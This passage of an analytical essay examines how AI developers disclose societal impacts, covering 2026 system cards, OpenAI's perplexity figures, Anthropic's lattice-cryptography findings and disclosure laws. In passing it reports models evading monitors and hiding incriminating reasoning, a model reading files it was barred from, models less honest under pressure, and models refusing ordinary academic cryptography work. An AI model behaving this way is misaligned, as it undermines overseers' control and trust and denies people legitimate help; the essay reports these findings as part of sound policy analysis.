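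Commercial interest also helps explain why toxic language gets the most attention. One interviewee said that businesses worry about their reputation and see toxicity as a corporate risk, but that bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. Slightly worse performance for speakers of one language may go unnoticed while harming more people than an embarrassing answer that can appear in a newspaper the next day.

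Some gaps in reporting are easier to excuse than others. Interviewees said that good tests do not exist for most kinds of social impact and that designing them takes a very long time. A non-profit developer that rents its computers said that some suppliers will not reveal even the postcode of their data centre, which makes it hard to work out the environmental impact of the electricity. Outsiders cannot fill all the gaps, because only the developer and its contractors know how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for which tasks.

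The remark about downplaying bias describes a company that notices a harm and chooses to say little about it. Some makers of AI music systems may have done the same with copyright.

A company that reports no bias test may still have run one. Suppose 100 companies each release a model, and 60 of them tested it for bias. Of these, 30 got good results and 20 of them published, while 30 got embarrassing results and only 5 of them published. Of the 75 companies that reported nothing, 35 had run the test. In this example, a reader who sees no report should lower their estimate that the company tested for bias only from 60% to about 47%.

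### Two system cards from September 2026

By late 2026 the leading companies were publishing far more than a vague mention of most dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models within two days of each other that September, so their reports are easy to compare. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) of more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

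| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms does the company name? | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, violence, self-harm, fraud, harm to teenagers, a model that oversteps its limits or evades monitoring | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, runaway AI research, a misaligned model, self-harm, harm to children, political bias, interference in elections |
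| What did it test? | Resistance to jailbreaks, answers to teenagers, destructive actions at work, evasion of monitors | Help with weapons, hacking skill, answers to harmful requests, social and political bias, honesty, evasion of safeguards |
| What did it change before release? | Encrypted the model, monitored its use inside the company, and added monitoring for customers | Set its cyber filters with a wider safety margin |
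| Did it consider not releasing? | No discussion in OpenAI's summary of the launch | No discussion in the executive summary |
| Do effects on jobs or the concentration of power appear? | Neither is among OpenAI's seven main points | Neither appears in a chapter or section heading |

Both companies report results that reflect badly on their models. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to do so in tests. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw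 in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to access.

Like DeepSeek's jailbreak figure, these unflattering results are strong evidence that people at both companies noticed the dangers. But laws in California and the European Union now require some of this reporting, so the companies have less choice about what to report.

### What changed before release

OpenAI's account of the changes to Astra's safeguards is fairly specific. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it tightened its controls on training and testing. Soon afterwards, it decided that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking skill, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It then encrypted the model, limited who in the company could use it, required alignment tests before internal use, and paused any work that did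 not meet the new rules. OpenAI says that using Astra internally shaped the monitoring it added for customers, which needs significant computing power.

A break-in prompted the first of these changes, and OpenAI's assessment of Astra's abilities prompted the stronger ones. Pausing work and paying for extra computing were sacrifices, and hundreds of employees would know if the company had invented them. This makes OpenAI's account more credible than a general statement that the company takes safety seriously.

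Anthropic's change also had a drawback. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than earlier models, the company kept a wide safety margin in the filters that block cyberattack requests, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests too. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when it launched the previous version in June, describes a similar choice. To release that model "both safely and quickly", the company made the filters strict enough to catch some harmless requests, and on average they acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. This explanation shows that Anthropic weighed safety and speed against convenience for users, and preferred inconveniencing some customers to releasing the model later with more accurate filters.

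Neither summary discusses whether the company should release the model at all. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven "most important things to know" about the Astra launch but doesn't mention that OpenAI had slowed the release in August. That delay, which the press reported, shows more clearly than anything in the overview that OpenAI treated holding the model back as a real option.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model with a "high" level of dangerous capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. On paper, this makes withholding such a model the default. But OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, and the seven points don't show how close the decision was.

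### Jobs, power and the people who label the data

Anthropic's card reports tests on real-world professional tasks, including legal and office work, but has no heading about the model's effects on jobs. The tests are in the capabilities chapter, where a higher score counts as an achievement. The same scores could also be used to start forecasting which workers the model might replace. Companies measure the ability because customers want to know about it, and may not go on to make that forecast.

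The card has sections on political bias, elections and influence campaigns, which all concern political power. These sections cover what users might do with the model or how it treats political views, but not how much power the model gives Anthropic itself.

Companies can reasonably defend these omissions, because effects on employment depend on who buys a model and how they use it, and a developer can say little about that on the day of release. Reuel and colleagues left inequality and the concentration of authority out of their study for a similar reason, and scored only properties that a developer can examine before deployment. The absence of employment from the headings of Anthropic's card suggests that effects on jobs are not part of the routine checks before a launch. The company does not necessarily ignore the subject, since its website has a separate section called "Economic Futures".

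Anthropic includes a short section on the people it hires, through other companies, to rate answers and test the model. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and are committed to safe working practices. The section omits how many people did the work, where they live and what they earned. It would probably score a 1 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used.

### Whether the tests decided anything

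A company may publish a test that had no effect on its decision to release a model. When OpenAI opened a web page for its safety results in 2025, it called them "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment" (quoted in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, Tom's Guide). Outsiders seldom see the other parts, which might include a rival's launch date or a customer's request.

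In June 2026, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of trusted partners. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company says it did this at the request of the US government, which had seen the models' capabilities in advance. Without that explanation, readers would probably have assumed that the company restricted access because of its own test results.

A small correction to the Astra card raises a similar doubt. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the release, OpenAI changed some of Astra's scores on a health-advice test because it had set the test up wrongly. If anyone consulted the original scores before approving the launch, they relied on wrong numbers. The decision may well have been right anyway, because other tests mattered more or the correction was small, but in that case this result had little to do with the decision.

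A test is more likely to have mattered if the company announced beforehand what result would stop the release. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Anthropic's November models, that the company does not do this clearly. In one of the biology exercises, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model. The equivalent estimate for an earlier Claude model was 8.4 days. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model remained below the company's second danger level for biology, which a model reaches only if it can substitute for rare experts.

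Mowshowitz agrees with that decision and thinks that most such decisions turn out well, but asks what number would have led to a different one. Without a stated limit, a reader cannot tell whether 20 or 40 days would have stopped the release, or whether Anthropic would have found a reason to continue. Anthropic also decided that the model had not crossed another danger level, which concerns models that speed up AI research. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic about this level. METR, which tests AI models, had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly three times.

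Companies have good reasons not to rely on a fixed score. Tests go out of date quickly, and a company that promised to stop at a certain score might choose an easier test. People can also consider things a score doesn't measure, such as the weak scientific judgement that Anthropic's graders noticed in the model's work. But outsiders can check a company's judgement only if it publishes its reasoning.

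OpenAI's November release offers clearer evidence that a concern affected the product. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both of its new models "critical" for cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI released them with stricter safeguards against hacking, which it said might interfere with some legitimate security testing. Security professionals are paying customers, so OpenAI would have had little reason to annoy them unless it cared about misuse or feared a regulator or another embarrassing incident.

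### Publishing a measurement to help others slow down

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures about its progress in training models and defended the decision by pointing to its likely consequences. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. The essay followed calls by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for companies to slow down together, which would require a way to tell how fast each is progressing.

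Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower figure means better prediction. Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured it on a collection of its internal source code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to the summary of the essay in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

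If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (e^−0.99), taking a geometric average. A score of 0.76 means about 47%, and 0.69 means about 50%. According to Pachocki, the seemingly small improvement from 37% to 47% took OpenAI from a fluent chatbot to new mathematics.

Pachocki weighs the consequences of the publication itself, a step missing from almost all impact statements. He writes that releasing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judges that the urgency of common safety measures outweighs that concern.

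Pachocki names a disadvantage to OpenAI there, but publication could also harm everyone else. Rivals who learn that remarkable abilities appeared at 0.76, and that OpenAI expects more near 0.70, have a target and a reason to hurry. Anthropic cited this kind of danger as its reason for not publishing capabilities research. Both companies say they want to keep progress from getting ahead of safety, but they reached opposite conclusions about what to publish. Anthropic's policy makes more sense if most readers are competitors, and OpenAI's if governments and other companies use the figures to agree on limits.

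OpenAI's perplexity figures don't reveal how to build a better model, so they probably help rivals less than a published training method would. They could help people who want to slow the AI race, since nobody can enforce a limit on progress without measuring it. The reactions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz 2026) were mostly grateful. Mowshowitz thanked OpenAI for sharing the information "at a real cost to itself", and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said it was more than Anthropic had done. The commentator Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, because much recent progress comes from using the same computers more efficiently.

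Perplexity has weaknesses as a common standard. Other companies cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement without its private code, and a model trained on similar code would score better without being more capable in general. The measure also describes the base model, before any training in reasoning. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a base model, so they would get the same score despite their very different results with jailbreaks.

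The essay also served OpenAI's interests. In it, the company told investors and customers that it had made rapid progress and expected more, and Sam Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a long time. A company with no interest in common limits could have published the same figures as an advertisement. Such a company would be less willing to let an outside body test its newest unreleased model on text no developer had seen, or to state the score at which it would stop and wait for the other developers.

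## Anthropic's cryptography results: outside review before publication, 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack on part of the mathematics behind new encryption standards, along with three papers that support a different kind of encryption. It had sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. Some of those cryptographers have published their own account, so outsiders have a source other than the company for what it did before publication.

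### What the models found

Encryption on the internet relies on problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as splitting a huge number into its prime factors. A large enough quantum computer could factor such numbers, so NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements meant to resist quantum attacks. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA is used for digital signatures.

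To break these schemes, an attacker has to work out a list of secret numbers from equations that each contain a small error. If the equations were exact, school algebra would be enough. With the errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows a practical method, even for a quantum computer. To keep the keys short, the designers built the equations from blocks with a repeating pattern, so that 256 numbers determine all 65,536 in a block. But attackers can try to exploit that pattern. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalls asking in 2022 why anyone would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting longer keys.

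Unreleased Claude models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. Anthropic's main paper sets out how the cost of the attack grows, and the panel that assessed the drafts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), summarised the formula. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the number of steps is roughly

steps = n^(p(k) × log n)

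where n is the size of a block, k depends on how many blocks the system uses, and p(k) grows with k. Steps of this kind increase much more slowly with n than anyone expected. To see why that need not help an attacker, suppose that p(k) is 20, and that an older attack takes 2^(n/2) steps. Both figures are invented.

| Block size n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
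| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,920 |

The new attack outperforms the old one only when the blocks are enormous. ML-KEM and ML-DSA never use blocks that large. They keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding blocks, which also greatly increases the number of operations the new attack needs. CIRG estimated that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of either standard. The older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible in practice.

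The attack still matters because it shows that the pattern can be exploited at all, and CIRG expects others to improve it soon. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in both standards. The company found no better attack using ordinary computers, and none on lattices without the pattern. Its three other papers strengthen the case for those unpatterned lattices, which are less efficient to use.

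### Two weeks in November

Anthropic shared the drafts on 16 November, as CIRG confirms. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the US government received them the same day.

The results did not stay entirely secret before publication. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, traces the public speculation to a story in *Nature* on 26 November. Two days later *The Guardian* reported rumours of important findings at AI laboratories, and people on social media began to claim that a laboratory could factor large numbers quickly, which would break much of today's encryption. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website, which listed 21 members and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Many readers thought this confirmed the worst of the rumours.

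Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who had been briefed, then posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a kind of fingerprint that can't be reversed to recover the original text, but anyone can guess a title and check whether its hash matches. Michael DeBono found the title this way with the help of two AI models, and it became public before the paper did.

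Anthropic published all four papers late on 30 November, and CIRG published its assessment the same day. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It also told organisations to move to those standards faster.

Anthropic may have planned to publish earlier. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, says the company first aimed for Wednesday 25 November, moved the date to Friday because of Thanksgiving, and then moved it again to Monday. The evidence is thin. It comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), a machine-written summary of another outlet's piece about Drake, and CIRG's statement mentions no earlier date. The dates do fit the calendar. Even if Drake is right, Thanksgiving explains the first postponement and he gives no reason for the second, so neither is a sign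 that Anthropic was worried about harm.

### What the reviewers advised

CIRG advised organisations to keep adopting the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It suggested choosing the strongest version each application can support and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme that fails. It also asked NIST to standardise more alternatives based on different mathematics.

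It advised AI companies to work with cryptographers and to report their failures as well as their successes, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each. If a strong model fails to break a scheme after a day, that is slightly reassuring, and a failure after six months is much more so. When companies report only the attacks that worked, readers can't tell which schemes the models never tried.

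It is unclear how much power the panel had. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found nothing on the panel's website about how it chooses cases or whether it has formal authority. Members serve in a personal capacity, and Weis said the panel was not an Anthropic group. But a panel can be free to criticise a publication without being able to stop it, and there is no public sign that CIRG could have stopped this one.

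### Why cryptographers have a routine for this

In coordinated disclosure, security researchers warn a manufacturer about a flaw before they publish it. The two sides agree on a date, and the researchers publish when the repair is ready or the date arrives, so the manufacturer cannot keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

Anthropic had followed this practice earlier in the year with HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), a Claude model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours, at a cost of around $100,000, and found a hidden symmetry in the scheme. For the smallest test version, this cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company told HAWK's designers about the flaw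 in June, then published the result in July and alerted NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers confirmed the flaw and withdrew the scheme.

The HAWK case was simple because Anthropic knew exactly whom to tell, and they could remove the danger before anyone relied on the scheme. Other discoveries fit the practice less well:

| Discovery | Who could act on a warning | What they could do | What became public |
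|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in HAWK | Its designers | Withdraw the scheme | The attack |
| Attack on patterned lattices | NIST and users of its standards | Choose stronger versions, prepare alternatives | The attack and its proof |
| Weaknesses in encryption now in use | Governments and companies that run it | Move to the new standards | That the weaknesses exist |
| A better way to train language models | No identifiable group | No known repair | Often the method or the model |

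The last row describes the usual situation in machine learning. The team that can copy voices could not write to everyone whose relatives a fraudster might impersonate, and it would have no fix to offer them. With nothing to wait for, any publication date is arbitrary, as Google DeepMind's reported six-month wait may have been. But machine learning researchers could use coordinated disclosure more often than they do. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards knows which company to tell, yet none of the nine teams in Happe and Cito's study that bypassed such safeguards reported telling the company.

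Even in mathematics, it can be hard to know whom a result will affect. CIRG mentions recent attacks on patterned lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A careful author of that refutation might not have thought to warn people who design encryption.

### How much the review shows

Nobody had to repair anything by 30 November, so the two weeks served mainly to find out what the attack meant for real systems. A computer had checked the proofs, which makes it less likely that Anthropic consulted cryptographers only to avoid an embarrassing mistake. Knodel points out that a verified proof does not establish a result's implications for security. CIRG's assessment mainly concerned those implications.

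The estimate of how many operations the attack would need is the best evidence that people weighed the consequences. Like Bethe's calculation before the first bomb test, it is an estimate of whether the feared harm could happen. According to Drake, Anthropic lowered its own estimate from about 2^10,000 operations to 2^1,000 before publication. Before the danger was called remote, CIRG's members used AI models to make the attack as efficient as they could, and they still estimated that it would need well over 2^1,000 operations. The size of Anthropic's revision is also a reason to take seriously the panel's warning that the attack will improve.

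Several people outside the company can confirm parts of this account, and they would have had to join in any deception. By the likelihood-ratio test, that makes the review stronger evidence than an impact statement. But it does not rule out other motives, and Anthropic gave up only two weeks. Experts' attention adds to a discovery's prestige. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time that month, which gave it good commercial reasons not to cause a panic about online banking.

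The public record does not show whether Anthropic considered keeping the lattice attack secret, but its handling of a second set of discoveries suggests that it treats secrecy as a real option. On 2 December US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that they had separately found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly reported them to the government, and would not publish their methods.

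Anthropic published an attack that threatens no working system and withheld others that might threaten one. Treating discoveries differently according to their danger reveals much more about a company's reasoning than publishing everything or nothing would. The government may deserve some of the credit, since the companies consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

### Complaints about the announcement

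Aaronson could not see why Anthropic had not released the lattice paper once the rumours started, given that it posed no imminent threat. For several days people worried about their savings and private messages. The paper could have calmed some of them, but only a few dozen insiders had it.

Knodel takes the opposite view. She writes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that commentators should have waited for the assessment instead of guessing at it. She still finds it ironic that the existence of a panel formed to give measured advice set off more speculation. Weis had replied to that complaint on the day, saying that people should not read his post as an announcement or a deliberate hint. Anthropic did not answer Otto's request for comment that weekend. Drake blames the leaks on carelessness, because too many people knew about the work and they discussed it on Slack.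 He still considers the review worthwhile overall.

Aaronson's suggestion would have had little downside, because the proof was ready and the attack could not hurt anyone yet. But without CIRG's estimate, the public would have had a difficult paper about weakened standards and no independent judgement of how much the findings mattered. Publishing a short notice that the findings did not affect encryption in use would have been quicker.

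Such a notice could have misled people. Much of the alarm was about encryption already in use, and the companies had found weaknesses there too. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be 'Nothingburger' in a Good Way*, contrasted the apocalyptic rumours with the modest papers that followed. Two days later the agencies made their announcement. The claims about fast factoring remain unconfirmed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early talk came from misreading Aaronson. But people were right to suspect that laboratories were holding something back. Anthropic almost certainly knew this when it released the lattice papers, and it may have had no safe way to say so. The company appeared to be open about the discovery it published, and readers who judged its discoveries by that one were reassured too soon.

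### The result and the capability behind it

The published review covers only what one algorithm does to encryption. Anthropic had also built models that can find such algorithms, which may matter far more. The attack on lattices will stay impractical unless somebody improves it, but the models can be used to look for attacks on one scheme after another. The papers contain little about how to build such a model, which is consistent with Anthropic's stated reluctance to publish capabilities research, but rivals do learn from them that building one is possible.

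The capability could be good for security. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued in July that AI had become good at breaking codes at an ideal time. The world is already replacing its encryption, so flaws that models find now can keep weak schemes out of the new systems, as happened with HAWK. Green's hope depends on some hard problems remaining hard to solve. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, also defends testing encryption by trying to break it. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

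That is a version of the "someone else will" argument, and it is stronger here than in most cases because the weaknesses were already in the mathematics. How much time defenders have still depends on how far behind the adversaries are. The companies evidently value that time, since they are keeping their methods secret and bringing forward the replacement of their own encryption to the first half of 2027.

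Both also said they were tightening security around their strongest models and adding safeguards to stop the models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used encryption. On the day it published the lattice papers, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect the model from theft. But Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, found no sign that the delay was connected to the cryptography results.

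Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, cites reports that the Trump administration then went further and asked the laboratories to stop this line of work, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did so. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. Such a pause responds to what the models can do, and would not have come from assessing a single paper.

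It also causes harm of its own. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but reports that AI models have begun refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic research that the same models would have assisted weeks earlier. He fears that the restrictions could give the National Security Agency the control over public cryptography that it has sought on and off for half a century. If he is right, many of the people who would find the next weakness and publish a repair are losing access. Only a week earlier, CIRG had asked the laboratories to collaborate more closely with these same researchers.

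## Disclosure rules and proposals, and what each would reveal

Anthropic chose to show its cryptography results to outsiders before publishing them. A university, several governments and some researchers have tried or proposed ways to make such steps routine, and most of these produce a document. The document is less useful to an outsider if a team that had never thought about the consequences could easily have written the same one.

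### Making the money wait

At Stanford University, researchers applying for a grant from a large AI institute must discuss the project's risks to society before they receive the money. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) designed and ran this Ethics and Society Review, and they describe its first year in *ESR*. Applicants add a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks and what they will do about them. After the institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, at least two professors with different backgrounds read each one. The institute releases the money when the review is complete, but it keeps the final decision.

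The panel read 41 proposals and sent 16 back for a reply, including all six of the largest. It eventually supported all 41, so passing the review reveals nothing about how well a particular team thought about the consequences.

The exchanges between the panel and the applicants are more revealing. One team planned to build a noninvasive stress sensor for workplaces. In its statement, the team noted that oppressive employers and governments might use the technology to watch people, and promised to take privacy seriously. This was generic, and the panel asked which design features would protect people. The team's reply covered data storage but ignored what might happen once somebody sold the technology. The team eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The promise was modest, but outsiders can check it by reading the papers.

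Many early applicants named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. Bernstein and colleagues responded by requiring applicants to give a strategy for reducing each danger and explain how their research design puts that strategy into practice. The new rule makes empty reassurance harder, but it could also penalise a team with good reason to call a danger negligible, as Bethe had before the first atomic bomb test.

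The evidence that the review changed research is mixed. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses, they said the review had influenced the project's design. But of 16 researchers interviewed, only four could name a concrete change they had made. One had reorganised the project around privacy. Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected one. Another thought the panel's questions could have helped if the team had not already collected its data, so even a review at the funding stage can come too late.

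An engineer recalled that before the panel read anything, the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to embarrass itself by missing obvious harms. In 26 of the 35 smaller projects, the panel still raised dangers that the applicants had not mentioned.

A careless team could now have a language model write the statement, and perhaps the emailed replies too. Bernstein and colleagues suggest replacing written replies with short meetings, mainly to make the process less hostile. Meetings would also make it harder to fake, because the team would have to talk with a philosopher and a doctor who had read the proposal. Outsiders would still need a published summary of the panel's questions and the team's answers to learn what was said.

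Other funders ask about social effects but put less pressure on applicants. Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders' criteria usually refer to "public benefit" and "societal needs", which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Stanford's panel has more influence because it can delay funding. Some researchers worried that such a panel might block important but uncomfortable work, and at least one panel member wanted to veto several projects. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still seek funding elsewhere, but this defence would be weaker if every funder adopted the same review.

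### A form for company researchers

Company researchers rarely apply for grants, so their employers would need to ask about consequences at another stage. Deng and colleagues used their interviews to design the Societal Impact Assessment, a form with 16 questions. Researchers describe the project and its intended uses, list who might benefit or be harmed, and consider harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse. They then judge how likely and how serious each harm is, and name who should reduce it.

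Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the form for a week. They reported spending 25 to 150 minutes on it and wrote 147 to 1,312 words. One intern had assumed that the tool they were building for blind people could do no harm, but found unintended consequences while filling in the form and planned to change the design. Another, who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning, found most of the questions about impact irrelevant and wrote the shortest response, at 147 words.

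All 15 said they would recommend the form to others, but eight would not commit to using it again. Many found it too long, and about half doubted that it suited their field. Interns at one company may face fewer obstacles than permanent staff. A week is also too short to find out whether anyone's research changed.

The length of the answers is a poor guide to the effort behind them. The two interns who spent 150 minutes wrote 702 and 1,136 words, while one who spent an hour wrote 1,143. Among the 13 who spent at least an hour, those who worked longer did not tend to write more. A language model could write all 16 answers in less than a minute, so a completed form is weak evidence of effort on its own.

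A form is harder to fake when someone who knows the project will read it. One of the specialists who advised Deng and colleagues had seen a "drastic improvement" in such assessments after researchers learned that their managers and some top executives would read them. But a junior employee who expects those readers might avoid writing anything that could annoy a manager.

Deng and colleagues also warn of "performative accountability", in which a company completes an assessment to look responsible and then carries on as before. They want outside experts to evaluate the assessments and affected communities to be able to contest them.

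### What the law requires

Legislators can demand documents that companies would not volunteer. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by signing the code or in some other way.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
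|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers write | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and summaries of risks from using models internally | Much the same, with a more detailed framework | A safety framework, and a report justifying each model's release |
| When | The model report by the day of release, the internal summaries usually every three months | The same | The model report by the time the model goes on the EU market |
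| Who reads it | The public, except for the internal summaries, which go to the state's emergency office | The public, except for the internal summaries, which go to the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Does publishing a method trigger a report? | No | No | No |

The two state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escapes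 its developer's or user's control. A company can therefore comply fully without writing about bias, job losses or voice-cloning fraud.

An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) called the approach of SB 53 "very light-touch" and explained that the law does not prescribe particular standards for the disclosures. A company must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers. It must also describe in its framework how it reviews those assessments when deciding on a release, but it does not have to publish its reasons for releasing a particular model or what else it considered. A careful company and a careless one could therefore satisfy the law with similar reports.

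The EU code comes closer to requiring companies to show that they weighed the consequences. Companies that sign its safety chapter have to justify why the remaining risks are acceptable, say under what conditions that justification would fail, and describe how they decided to proceed. A company that had never weighed the risks against anything would find this harder to write. But the full report, the most informative of these documents, goes to the AI Office, and the public sees less of it than of the others.

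Both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This makes it risky for a company to report a test it never ran. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the text published by the State Senate. For the smallest company that counts as large, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment might matter more than the fine. New York can also penalise a company for breaking its own framework. This gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, because a company can hardly break a promise to take "appropriate" steps. The requirement to describe the framework "in detail" limits this vagueness if the regulator enforces it.

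None of these rules would have covered many of the advances in the earlier cases. Under both state laws, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others, and publishing a paper does not do that. Google could publish another idea as important as the transformer without writing a report. Anthropic did not release the models behind its lattice attack, so publishing the attack did not require a model report either. Anthropic's summaries of risks from internal use might cover those models, but the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. DeepSeek released R1's weights, but R1 took only a few per cent of the computing that would bring it under the state laws.

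Extending the duty to methods would be difficult because legislators would have to define which methods matter, and a broad definition would cover thousands of harmless papers. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

The state rules may also change. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, after the governor objected that the original was not specific enough. A December 2025 federal order tells agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

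### Recommendations for researchers and conferences

Professional norms can cover the papers that these laws miss. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI, the non-profit that Salesforce consulted about its language model, made six recommendations to researchers, their managers and the organisers of conferences and journals.

| Recommendation | What outsiders would see | Could a careless team produce it cheaply? |
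|---|---|---|
| Report a paper's contribution, motivation, possible consequences and use of computing | A passage in the paper | Mostly yes |
| Make discussion of consequences normal | Usually nothing | Nothing to produce |
| Review consequences early in a project | A description of the procedure, at most | Yes, if nobody checks how the team used it |
| Commend people who point out harms | Perhaps an award | Yes |
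| Have peer reviewers judge how well authors discuss consequences | The reviews, where conferences publish them | Less easily, because reviewers can object |
| Send risky papers to a separate panel of specialists | The panel's decision, if it publishes one | No, because the panel does its own analysis |

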